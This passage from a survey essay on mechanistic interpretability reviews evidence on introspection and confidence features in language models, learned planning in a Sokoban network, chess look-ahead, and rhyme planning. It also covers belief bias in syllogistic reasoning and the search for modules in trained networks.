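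Still, this is some of the best evidence so far that a meta-level function can have parts of its own. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that the check on whether the model knows a name seems to operate separately from the recall of facts about that name. But that separation also explains the mistake about Karpathy, because the check predicts whether recall will succeed based on the name, not on what recall produces. Lindsey suggests that a model can do this without examining its own activations. A check that used the result of recall would more plausibly count as monitoring, but it would also be less separate from the knowledge it monitored.

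### Familiar names or stored answers?

A "known name" feature might only track how common a name is in text. Ferrando and colleagues defined "known" by what the model could recall, but models generally recall more about names that appear often. "Turquoise Submarine" is both unknown to the model and much rarer than "Yellow Submarine". They also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As they had predicted, the "unknown" features were more active on these songs, but new songs are also rare in the training data.

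Two details favour the rival reading. In the mistake about Karpathy, the model recognised the name but lacked the answer. And when Ferrando and colleagues searched for the features, they measured them at the name, which came before the words specifying which fact they wanted. The features could therefore track whether the model knew something about a film, but not whether it knew who directed it.

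However, a rule about common names could be a way of monitoring what a network knows. Someone who hears that a stranger was once prime minister might think, "I would have heard of him." She is using the fact that prime ministers are famous to judge her own memory. A network could likewise use the frequency of a name as a cue to what it has stored. The feature would then use object-level information for a meta-level task.

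An experiment could separate a cue like this from a check on the stored facts. Researchers could train a small model on text that includes two groups of invented people. Names in the first group would each appear 1,000 times in attendance lists, with no other information. Names in the second would each appear 50 times, always with the sport the person plays. A feature for common names should be more active on the first group, while a feature for stored facts should be more active on the second.

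The researchers could then edit the model to erase the stored fact about which sport someone in the second group plays. The edit wouldn't change how often the name had appeared in training, so a feature based on frequency should stay the same, but if a part of the model checks the stored fact, its output should change. A simpler version would use an existing model whose training text is public, and compare names that are equally common in that text but differ in how much the model can recall about them.

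Neither Ferrando and colleagues nor Lindsey and colleagues matched names by frequency in their main experiments, so those results fit both readings.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict a wrong answer before the model writes it. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, the best feature in a small Gemma chat model would be more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time. In ordinary text, it was active on news reports about a fire whose cause was still under investigation or a patient whose condition the hospital hadn't disclosed. So the model may use the same feature for a fact about the world, that nobody has revealed something, and a fact about itself, that it doesn't know something.

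### Neurons that adjust confidence

A network could also adjust its confidence in every word it writes, not only in answers about particular names. A language model gives each possible next token a score. It turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the scores to 1, 0.5 and 0 changes the probabilities to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The ranking is the same, but the model assigns a lower probability to its first choice.

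*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons" that have much this effect in small models such as GPT-2 Small. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. These neurons rely on a step near the end of the network that rescales the activations to a standard size before the model computes each token's score. An entropy neuron adds to the activations in a direction that has almost no effect on any token's score.

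For example, suppose the activations have length 10, and the neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to them. The total length is then √(10² + 17.3²), or about 20. After rescaling to the standard size, the original part is half as large as it would have been without the neuron, so the scores are roughly half as large too.

This is close to adjusting one kind of heuristic and leaving the other alone, because the neuron changes the model's confidence without changing which answer it ranks highest. But other neurons in the same study mix the two. As a model becomes less confident, its predictions tend to move closer to the overall frequency of each token in text, and "token frequency neurons" help control this shift. In effect, the model uses a fact about language, how common each token is, to handle its own uncertainty.

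The neurons that lower confidence may be responding only to the kind of text, not to what the network knows. After "The stranger's name was", any network should be unsure, because many names could follow. But "The capital of Burkina Faso is" has one right continuation, so only a network that hasn't learned it should be unsure. A better test of monitoring would compare the neurons on questions like this in a model that knows the answer and one that doesn't.

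### Noticing an injected thought

Since 2025, researchers have also tested whether a model can report on its own activations. Lindsey tested several Claude models. He made a steering vector for each concept, such as "bread", told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when a concept was injected at the best layer and strength. To succeed, it had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. If the true false-alarm rate were 3%, a result like that would have only about a 5% chance of occurring, so false alarms can't easily explain the successes.

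In one odd failure, the model denied noticing an injection of "ocean" but added that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the experiment with openly available models, including Gemma 3 27B. The false alarms turned out to be essential for interpreting the results:

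| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Reported an injection when there was one | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | About 40% | 42.3% |
| Chat model | 10.8% | 0% |
| Chat model with its refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The base model often reported injections, but it did so just as often when there weren't any. The chat model reported fewer, but its reports were always right. Removing the direction linked to refusals made the chat model much better at detecting injections, perhaps because training had taught it to deny having thoughts.

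An OLMo model began to notice injections only when it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The previous stage, in which it learned to imitate example answers, didn't produce this ability. Nobody trained these models to notice injections, so the ability is probably a side effect of something else they learned.

The circuit in Gemma resembles the default refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "gate" features promotes the answer "No". Injecting a concept activates many weaker features, which together suppress the gates. Some of these weaker features are specific to the concept's subject, such as geology for granite. When the researchers reset the most important gates to their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Detecting an injection and naming the concept relied mostly on different layers.

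One rival explanation is that an injection makes the model say "yes" to everything. Lindsey tested this with unrelated questions whose answer should be no, and injections didn't make the model say "yes" more often. But *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites Godet's finding that injections pushed Mistral-22B towards "yes" about as strongly on questions like "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as on questions about the injection. Godet later found that the model still did better than chance on a version of the test that didn't ask for a yes or no.

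Another possibility is that the injection makes the text of the prompt seem unlikely, and the model detects the mismatch. Lederman and Mahowald found that this could explain some but not all of the behaviour.

Models can also do much better with help. In one experiment, adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt raised a Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%. Rivera and Africa trained models to detect up to 95.5% of injected concepts that weren't in their training, with no false alarms. These results suggest that the low rates partly reflect how researchers ask, though results from specially trained models show what a network can learn to monitor rather than what it already monitors.

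Another experiment by Lindsey tests something closer to what a model might need to do in ordinary use. He forced a model to answer "bread" where it made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into its activations before the forced answer, the model was more likely to say it had meant it, and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting the concept after the answer didn't have this effect. So the model's answer seems to depend on a record of what it was about to say, and not only on whether the word fits the text. Injection also worked best at a different layer than in the main experiment, which suggests that a model has several monitoring mechanisms instead of a single general one.

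### Reporting and controlling activations

An injected thought is artificial, so other researchers have used activations that occur naturally. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) borrowed from neurofeedback, in which people see a measure of their brain activity and try to change it. They chose a direction in a model's activation space and showed the model sentences, each labelled 0 or 1 according to the activation it had produced along that direction. The model then had to label a new sentence.

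Accuracy improved with more examples but stayed well below the best possible performance. The models did best with a direction that separated moral from immoral behaviour, and they did better with directions along which activations varied more. Li and colleagues conclude that a model can monitor only a small part of its activation space.

But a model could succeed without monitoring anything. If "Helping others is kind" is labeled 1 and "Deceiving people is fine" is labeled 0, anyone can guess the label of a new sentence about kindness. The task would then be about ethics, and another model could do it just as well.

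*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to rule this out by changing the model's internal state and checking whether its report changed too. It presents the result as preliminary evidence of monitoring. But changing the state might also change how the model interprets the sentence, which could alter the report without any monitoring.

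Li and colleagues also asked models to shift their activations towards one of the labels. This worked much better when the model wrote its own sentence than when the researchers supplied one. The better result isn't surprising, because a model that writes a kind sentence will naturally have the activations that go with kindness. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) argues that this explanation could also apply when the sentence is supplied, because the model may still be preparing to write a kind sentence of its own.

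A stricter test had the model repeat the same sentence 50 times and gave it a score after each attempt, without explaining what the score measured. In some sessions the score rewarded positive sentiment, for example, and in others negative sentiment. If the model could control its activations, they should have moved in opposite directions in the two kinds of session, but they often drifted the same way, even when the scores were random. The two kinds of session differed significantly in the expected direction in 45 of 120 comparisons, but all the effects were small and varied between models and subjects.

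In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the test that compared models. One model wrote sentences to raise or lower a score computed from its own activations. Other models then wrote sentences to change the same score, with the same feedback. If the first model had private access to its activations, it should have done better than an equally skilled outsider.

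Gemma-4-31B moved its own score by 24 points on a scale where most sentences fell within a 100-point range, and Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11. The other three models hardly moved theirs. But other models of similar skill moved Gemma's and Qwen's scores about as much as Gemma and Qwen had, so learning which sentences earn good scores was apparently enough to move them.

Baldelli and colleagues then fixed the sentence so that models couldn't rely on their choice of words. Seven of ten models showed no control. Gemma-4-31B and two Qwen models showed a small but consistent effect, with scores differing by up to 2 points between instructions to raise and lower them. These results show limits on models' ability to change their activations more than on their ability to detect them, since a system can detect a state without being able to control it.

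## Do networks that plan keep the planner apart from their knowledge of the game?

Games are a good place to look for a separate planner because they have few rules and researchers know what a plan should contain. The best-studied case is Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The worker can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The usual research version has four boxes, four targets and an 8 × 8 area to move in.

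In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that became very good at Sokoban through reinforcement learning. It had no built-in planning routine or program for predicting what a push would do. It got a reward for putting boxes on targets, a larger one for finishing the puzzle, and a small penalty for every step. Yet it solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move, which suggests that it used that time to work on the puzzle.

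The network has about 1.3 million weights, which is tiny by the standards of language models. It runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Each layer carries activations over from one tick to the next, including 32 numbers for every square of the board.

### Reading a plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a network of this kind. For each square, one probe predicted whether the worker would later step onto it, and from which side. Another predicted whether the worker would push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes used only the 32 numbers for that square, but they did far better than probes that used the picture of the board. Their predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, traced routes from boxes to targets.

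The arrows changed as the network calculated. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. In one puzzle, the first planned route took a box down a short corridor, where the box would have cut the worker off from another box. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaced it. In other puzzles, the routes for two boxes led to the same target until one of them changed. When Bush and colleagues made the worker stand still for five steps, the arrows came to match its later moves more closely.

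The researchers also changed the network's plans. They made 200 puzzles in which the worker could take a short or a long route, and 200 more with the same choice for a box. They used the probes' directions as steering vectors, adding "never" to squares on the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. Steering the last layer made the worker take the long route and solve the puzzle 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random vectors. For the box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The network was therefore using these plans to choose its moves.

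However, changing a plan doesn't change the process that makes plans. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) edited single steps of the plan in much harder puzzles. On average, the box went in the chosen direction 49% of the time. The edit tended to fail when the new push would have left the box stuck. If the researchers imposed a poor plan and then stopped editing, the network usually came up with a better one.

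### How a route grows on the board

A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains much of how the network makes these plans. The researchers could read the plan without probes. A channel is the grid formed by taking one of the 32 numbers across the whole board. In a "path channel", a high value on a square means that a box or the worker will leave that square in a particular direction. One channel might stand for "box goes down" and another for "box goes right". Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover later ones.

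The researchers classed 59 of the three layers' 96 channels as path channels. Erasing what these had stored from the previous step lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the share by 41.3%.

The network extends routes using kernels, small blocks of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. In a simplified example, a box is on A1, the top left corner of a 3 × 3 patch of floor, and the target is on C3. The worker has room to walk all the way around the patch.

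1. The weights that read the board detect the box and activate "down" and "right" on A1. They also detect the target and activate "right" on B3 and "down" on C2, because a push from either square would put the box on the target.
2. A push down from A1 would take the box to A2, so an extension kernel activates "down" on A2. Another activates "right" on B1 for the same reason. Other kernels work backward. A push right from A3 would bring the box to B3, so they activate "right" on A3, and similarly "down" on C1.
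3. The pieces now join up. A push down from A2 leads to A3, where "right" is already active, and a push right from B1 leads to C1, where "down" is.
4. Negative signals at the target stop both routes from running past it.
5. "Down" and "right" are both active on A1, and each suppresses the other. If "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, "down" soon wins, and the worker pushes the box down first.

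Just before the last step, the board looks like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Box: down or right | Right | Down |
| 2 | Down | | Down |
| 3 | Right | Right | Target |

If there is a wall on A3, it makes "down" negative on that square, and the backward kernel passes the negative value up to A2 and then to A1. "Down" becomes weaker than "right" on A1, so the box takes the other route. The network can therefore use the same kernels to extend a route and to drop it.

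Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by changing the negative values on wall squares to positive ones. In one puzzle, the network then planned a route through a wall. Across many puzzles, the change stopped failing routes from weakening in 85% of cases for the long-term channels, but in only 49% for the short-term channels, where negative values also have other uses.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, had the same kinds of channels and kernels. The network sometimes works on one box, switches to a second and then returns to the first to save steps, but the researchers can't explain what determines when it switches. That mechanism controls what the network works on next, so it may be the closest thing in the network to a meta-level heuristic.

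### Where the rules of the game are

In this network, the extension kernels encode the Sokoban rule that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right. They also carry out a step in the search, planning the next push from wherever the last one leaves the box. Removing them would take away the search and part of the network's knowledge of how boxes move. In this respect, the network is more like Lenat's single pool of rules than Davis's separate layers.

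The rest of its knowledge is more spread out. The path channels get the layout of the current puzzle from the weights that read the board and from other channels that mark things such as targets. The choice between routes depends on connections between the channels for different directions. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between "down" and "right" in a puzzle with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. The network could still extend routes but could no longer choose one, so proposing routes is partly separate from choosing between them. By Lang's test, though, the choice is object-level because its output is a route, not a heuristic.

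Two of the network's preferences about how to search aren't stored in a separate part of the network. The first is for going straight. The kernels that continue a route in the same direction have larger weights than those that turn it, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight. The order in which rules are tried comes from the sizes of the weights in the rules themselves, whereas Davis would have written a meta-rule to try one kind of rule before another.

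The network's second preference is for short routes. Because routes grow only a few squares per tick, a short one usually joins up first and suppresses its rivals. To test this, the researchers started the network with two partly finished routes, one 13 squares long in total and the other 7. When each needed two more squares, the network chose the longer route, which had reached the target with a stronger activation. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it chose the shorter. The network probably has no part that compares the lengths of routes.

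It is also debatable whether this process counts as search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network didn't generate several plans and compare their values. The 2025 account describes competing routes, each with something like a value, and presents the network as a real example of a learned optimiser. But the same activations represent both the routes and their values, so the network doesn't keep its plans apart from its assessment of them.

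### New puzzles, new routes and new rules

A general-purpose search should work with a new goal or new rules. In one sense, the network gets a new goal in every puzzle, because the targets are in different places. Bush and colleagues also tested it on puzzles unlike those in its training. With five or six boxes, it still planned routes to the targets. When a wall appeared partway through a puzzle and blocked a route, it found another. It even planned routes for boxes when there was no worker on the board to push them, though in some of these puzzles the plan later disappeared.

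The planner also works on some larger boards. The last part of the original network accepts only one board size, so the 2024 study replaced it with simple probes that read the next move from the path layers. The modified network solved some puzzles with three to four times the area of those it was trained on. It failed on zig-zag corridors in grids larger than 15 × 15, because the activations faded as the route got longer. When the 2025 study multiplied the weights that maintain and update the plan by 1.2, the network solved these puzzles in grids up to 25 × 25. Larger increases sometimes left the plan stuck in a loop.

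The pattern of weights in an extension kernel determines where a push takes a box, while their overall size affects how far a plan can reach. A researcher can therefore lengthen the plan without changing the movement rule, even though the same weights store both.

All these tests kept the same kind of goal and the same rules for moving boxes, but the description of the weights suggests which rules would be easy to change. Suppose the worker could pull boxes but not push them. A box moving right would still end up one square to the right, so the kernels that extend its route would still be correct. The rule about pushing seems to be in the connections that turn a box's route into the worker's, which, for example, put the worker one square above a box to push it down. Reversing these connections might let the network plan some pulls, though its heuristics for avoiding stuck boxes would not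 suit the new rules.

If every push moved a box two squares, the extension kernels would be wrong, and so would the search that uses them. The magic doors that Helm-Burger suggested adding to a maze would probably cause the same problem, because each kernel extends a route only to nearby squares. So even within one small network, some rules may be separate from the planner while others are part of it.

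Unlike the Othello network, where many rules applied only to particular squares, this network applies its kernels equally well all over the board. Its designers built that in by making it use the same kernel everywhere, so it isn't evidence that training tends to produce general rules.

### Walking in circles

One of the network's behaviors looks like a heuristic about thinking. Before touching a box, the worker sometimes walks in a circle back to where it started. Each step lowers the reward by 0.1 without bringing the puzzle closer to being solved. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty puzzles, and most began within the first five steps.

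Walking in circles gives the network more ticks to calculate. To see whether it used them, the researchers measured how well the plan read by a probe matched the worker's later moves, using a score that penalizes both missed moves and false alarms. On hard puzzles, the score was about 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at similar times when the worker wasn't circling. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 points per step otherwise. So the worker circled when its plan was poor, and the plan improved faster than usual while it did.

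Giving the network six steps to think before it could move also eliminated about 75% of the early cycles. Its success rate rose by 4.7%, partly because it avoided pushing the first box too soon. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a different test, in which the network got the extra time just before a cycle would have begun, and 82% of cycles disappeared.

The researchers also trained new versions that could choose to do nothing, with a smaller penalty than for moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more these versions stood still, while the total time they spent standing still or circling hardly changed. This is good evidence that most of the circling isn't just clumsiness. The rewards could easily encourage circling. Finishing a puzzle earns 10 points and a four-step circle loses 0.4, so if we ignore the smaller rewards, circling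 increases the expected reward whenever it raises the chance of finishing by more than 4 percentage points.

It is less clear that the network has learned a rule such as "take more time when the plan is poor". A probe trained to detect whether the worker was in a cycle scored only 31%, compared with 12.8% for always guessing yes. Taufeeque and colleagues think this suggests that the network doesn't represent whether it is circling. It could still have a rule for starting to circle, but a simpler rule about boxes, "don't push a box until its route is strongly active", might be enough to explain the circling. While no route is strong enough, the worker still has to move somewhere, and it may go in circles.

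When a puzzle has become impossible, the worker circles until time runs out, which favours the simpler rule. More thinking can't help at that stage, so the network seems to be responding to the lack of a usable plan rather than estimating whether extra time would be worthwhile. Researchers could test this by writing a complete plan into the path channels at the start of a puzzle. If the circling stopped, that would show it depends on the state of the plan. To find a separate rule for buying time, they would need an ablation that stopped the circling but left the network equally good at planning when it had thinking steps.

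The simpler rule would still be a meta-level rule, since it determines when the network stops planning and acts. The network would use the strength of a route both to represent where a box should go and to measure how ready the plan is. This is a kind of monitoring, but an ablation that removed the measure would also remove part of the plan.

### Looking ahead in chess

An earlier but less detailed example comes from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the part of Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves. They chose puzzles with a single best line of play that is hard to find without looking ahead. For instance, a player might have to give up a knight to get checkmate two moves later.

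Patching activations on the squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of next move. Probes and attention-head ablations also gave evidence of look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues didn't determine how the look-ahead worked, or whether the network compared several lines of play.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers more than one line. The network could use information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and it used similar internal mechanisms for nearer and more distant moves, as one would expect if it had a reusable procedure. But the look-ahead varied a lot with the position, so it might depend on recognising particular kinds of tactic.

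*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that the network's learned preferences can override look-ahead. It examines "forgotten" puzzles, where the network loses a correct solution. Ruthenis similarly describes a search whose output older heuristics can overrule. Such overriding suggests that look-ahead and quick judgements about moves are distinguishable in this network, though both are judgements about chess.

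These experiments changed what the network was considering but not its goal. Losing chess, in which players try to get rid of all their pieces, would be a good test of changing the goal because most pieces still move in the usual way. Researchers could retrain only the part of the network that turns the final activations into a move. If the network then looked ahead to good ways of losing pieces, its look-ahead would be fairly independent of the goal. If it needed extensive retraining throughout, the goal would probably be built into its look-ahead.

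### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models can also prepare for something they will write later. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet. If the first line ends in "night", the model could write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme at the end, or it could choose "light" first and write a line that leads to it.

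Lindsey and colleagues found features for possible rhyming words already active at the line break. When they suppressed the features for the planned word and injected another word there, the model often wrote a different line that ended in the new word. The same intervention didn't change the rhyme when they made it elsewhere, and *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) presents this dependence on location as the strongest evidence for planning.

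This is quite a clean example of changing a goal without changing the model's knowledge. The injected features specify an ending, and the model still uses its knowledge of English to reach it. As with function vectors, though, the researchers changed the goal and didn't find a separate set of rules for how to plan a line.

Later work on openly available models gives mixed evidence of planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyme from the activations at different points. The probes did well at the line break and worse over the words that followed, and the signal at the line break appeared only in larger models. This alone is weak evidence of a plan, because the last word of the first line already determines the rhyming sound. A probe could succeed by detecting a record of that sound even if the model hadn't chosen a word.

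Interventions are more informative. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line in Qwen-3 models. In models with 8 to 14 billion weights, this changed the last word of the second line. They then tested whether the models had also adapted the words in between. As long as the steering was still on, the models were just as likely to produce the injected rhyme after the middle words of the original line as after those of the new one. So steering could change the last word even when the words before it had been written for a different one.

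*What's the plan?* (2026) divides planning into two stages, choosing the ending and writing words that lead up to it, and counts a model as planning only if it does both. A simple example of the second stage is writing "an" because the answer will begin with a vowel. The paper reports evidence of planning in a set of 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights.

By contrast, *Planning or Improvisation?* found that the intervention can fail outside the original model. When the researchers injected a word throughout the writing of the line, it was the first word in 1,540 of the 1,545 lines where it appeared, and the rhyme never changed to match it. The injected direction seems to have made these models write the word immediately rather than end the line with it. A feature for a word is therefore not enough to show that a model has a plan, and whether researchers can redirect a plan may depend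 on the model and on where they intervene.

Replacing one rhyming word with another also leaves the rules of the poem unchanged. A harder test would be to ask the model for two lines whose last words begin with the same letter but don't rhyme. If the model selected a suitable word at the line break and the same components then guided the writing towards it, those components would be helping it plan more than one kind of ending. If different components did this instead, the apparent planner might be a set of heuristics for writing rhymes.

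## Do knowledge and reasoning procedures drive each other?

Someone who notices that 24 is 6 × 4 will probably work out 17 × 24 by multiplying 17 by 6 and then by 4, so she needs to know 6 × 17 rather than 20 × 20. Her beliefs about the numbers affect her method, which in turn affects which beliefs she uses. The strongest form of the one-web view holds that everything in a network works like this. Each heuristic helps determine when the others apply, so nobody could change what a network knows without also changing how it reasons.

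Two things can drive each other and still be separate. A thermostat responds to a room's temperature by switching a boiler, which changes the temperature, yet a plumber can replace the boiler and keep the thermostat. Similarly, Davis's METARULE001 used a fact about the economy to reorder the rules about stocks, even though the metarule was in a separate layer.

Researchers can test whether two supposed parts of a network influence each other or aren't separate at all by holding the signal between them constant. Suppose one part stores beliefs and sends a single number to another part, which chooses a reasoning method. If researchers fix that number, changing the beliefs won't change the choice of method. If the same weights do both jobs, there may be no such signal to fix.

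### A valid argument with a false conclusion

Logic is a good place to look for the influence of beliefs, because whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it. Take this argument:

1. All canines are cats.
2. All canines are dogs.
3. Therefore, some dogs are cats.

The argument is valid, assuming there is at least one canine. Any canine is a cat by the first premise and a dog by the second, so at least one dog is a cat. The first premise and the conclusion are both false, but validity only requires that the conclusion would be true if the premises were.

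The reverse can also happen. "No dogs are cats, and no canines are cats, so some dogs are canines" has true premises and a true conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If we replace "canines" with "trees", the premises are still true but the conclusion, "some dogs are trees", is false.

People often accept invalid syllogisms (two-premise arguments) because they believe the conclusion, a tendency known as belief bias. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reported a similar bias in the language models of the time. Both people and models judged syllogisms more accurately when the content supported the logic. On simpler inferences, both were very accurate and the content made little difference.

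Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten newer models and also looked inside them. They used 1,280 syllogisms that covered all 64 possible pairs of premise forms, half of them with true conclusions. The models either answered at once or wrote out their reasoning first:

| Correct judgements (%) | Qwen2.5-32B, at once | Qwen2.5-32B, with reasoning | Qwen3-14B, at once | Qwen3-14B, with reasoning |
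|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |

The researchers measured bias by averaging how much a true conclusion raised a model's accuracy on valid arguments and how much a false conclusion raised it on invalid ones. When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, these gaps were 39.1 and 30.5 points, for an average of 34.8. A model that judged validity only by whether it believed the conclusion would score 100, and one that ignored its beliefs would score 0, so Qwen2.5-32B used both logic and belief. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the bias fell below 10 points in Qwen2.5-32B and almost disappeared in Qwen3-14B.

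### Where "valid" overlaps with "true"

To find the source of the bias, Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a direction for each model by averaging its activations just before it labeled an argument valid and subtracting the average just before it labeled one invalid. They computed a second direction the same way from another task, where the model labeled single statements true or false.

The "true" and "valid" directions had a similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 in the two models in the table. In some of the late layers, adding the "true" direction could make a model accept an argument it had rejected, and adding the "valid" direction could make it accept a statement it had called false. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in similarity was associated with about 5.6 more points of bias.

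The overlap might only reflect a shared last step that turns approval into an answer, since "true" and "valid" are both favourable verdicts. In a control experiment, however, the direction for judging requests "harmless", also a favourable verdict, had little in common with the one for "valid", which makes this explanation less likely. Still, people often use "valid" loosely to mean "true", as in "a valid point", and the directions only worked in late layers, just before the verdict. The models could have computed truth and validity in different places and mixed them at the end.

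The overlap was also about as large when the models wrote out their reasoning, although most of the bias had gone. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model calls an argument valid when its logic signal plus half its belief signal is above zero. If the model answers at once, a valid argument with a false conclusion might give +0.4 for logic and −1 for belief. The total is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the model rejects the argument. After written reasoning, the logic signal might rise to +2, which makes the total 1.5. Belief still lowers the total by 0.5, but this no longer changes the answer.

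Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from the training text, where most valid arguments also have true premises. Training on such text does little to make a model represent "this follows" and "this is true" separately. If they are right, a better mix of examples might produce a network that keeps the two further apart.

They also tried to reduce the bias by steering the model. They averaged the activations over all the validity problems, subtracted the average over all the true-or-false problems, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at a single layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, at the layer that gave the best results, bias fell from 34.8 to 7.2 points, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made almost as many mistakes as before, but they depended much less on whether the conclusion was true. In Qwen3-14B, bias fell from 21.3 to 4.3 points.

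This vector contains nothing about dogs or cats. Like a function vector, it represents which task the model is doing. It may work like a reminder to judge the form of the argument and ignore the conclusion, which would be advice about how to reason. If so, the experiment shows that researchers can weaken the influence of belief on logic without retraining the model. It is less clear whether logic influences belief, because they tested the vector on validity problems and not on whether the model could still tell true statements from false ones.

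Other methods can reduce the bias. In earlier work, some of the same researchers trained models on syllogisms made of invented words, so the models had no prior beliefs about the content. They also describe a steering method by Valentino and colleagues that shifts activations from those that lead to biased answers towards those that lead to correct ones. This method can work without showing where the bias comes from.

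A circuit for syllogisms suggests that the mixing is only partial. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) examines how models complete arguments such as "All A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are". The circuit suppresses B, the term that the premises share, which leaves C as the answer. When real words replaced the letters, additional attention heads that carry world knowledge also affected the answer. The answer therefore seems to come from two sets of components rather than one set that does both jobs, though the two might overlap in larger models.

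The bias shows that a network's knowledge can affect how it checks whether a conclusion follows, even when that knowledge should be irrelevant. This check applies to any subject, but it isn't a meta-level heuristic, so none of this is direct evidence about such heuristics.

### Building the two paths in

Some networks have separate paths by design. Anthony (2026), in *AI Mental Models*, trained a tiny network to predict, for each of the 64 syllogisms, what share of people choose each of eight conclusions or say that nothing follows. An "intuition" path passes the syllogism through 4 units. A "deliberation" path has five groups of 4 units and a gate that sets how much each group contributes. Both paths take the same input, and neither receives anything from the other.

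On syllogisms outside the training set, the deliberation path's predictions correlated at 0.82 with people's answers, and the intuition path's at 0.73. But the deliberation path has 470 parameters and the intuition path has 165, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deliberating. An ordinary network with 2,505 parameters and no separate paths reached 0.71, which wasn't statistically significantly different from the deliberation path's result.

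The design can't test belief bias, because the network receives only the form of each syllogism, not the meaning of its words. The two paths also can't drive each other.

The deliberation path is more informative, since training could determine how its five groups were used. In one run, removing the most important group cut the correlation from 0.85 to 0.26, while removing another made no difference. In all five runs with different starting points, the network came to rely mainly on some of the groups. The gate is a little like a meta-level heuristic, because it favours certain ways of handling a syllogism in response to that syllogism. However, Anthony built the gate, so the experiment shows that a network will use a selector it is given but doesn't show that it will develop one.

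### Looking for modules in the weights

Researchers have also looked for separate parts in networks that weren't designed to have them. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated weights as links between neurons, with larger weights as stronger links, and looked for groups of neurons with strong links to each other and weak links to the rest. Trained networks often divided into such groups more cleanly than networks with the same weights in shuffled positions. Training therefore tends to produce some clustering, but link strengths don't show what each cluster does.

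In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) froze a trained network and searched for the smallest set of weights that could still do one part of its task. The network tended to use different weights for different sub-tasks, but it often used different weights for separate instances of the same sub-task too. For example, a network that had to add two separate pairs of numbers largely learned addition twice instead of using one set of weights for both.

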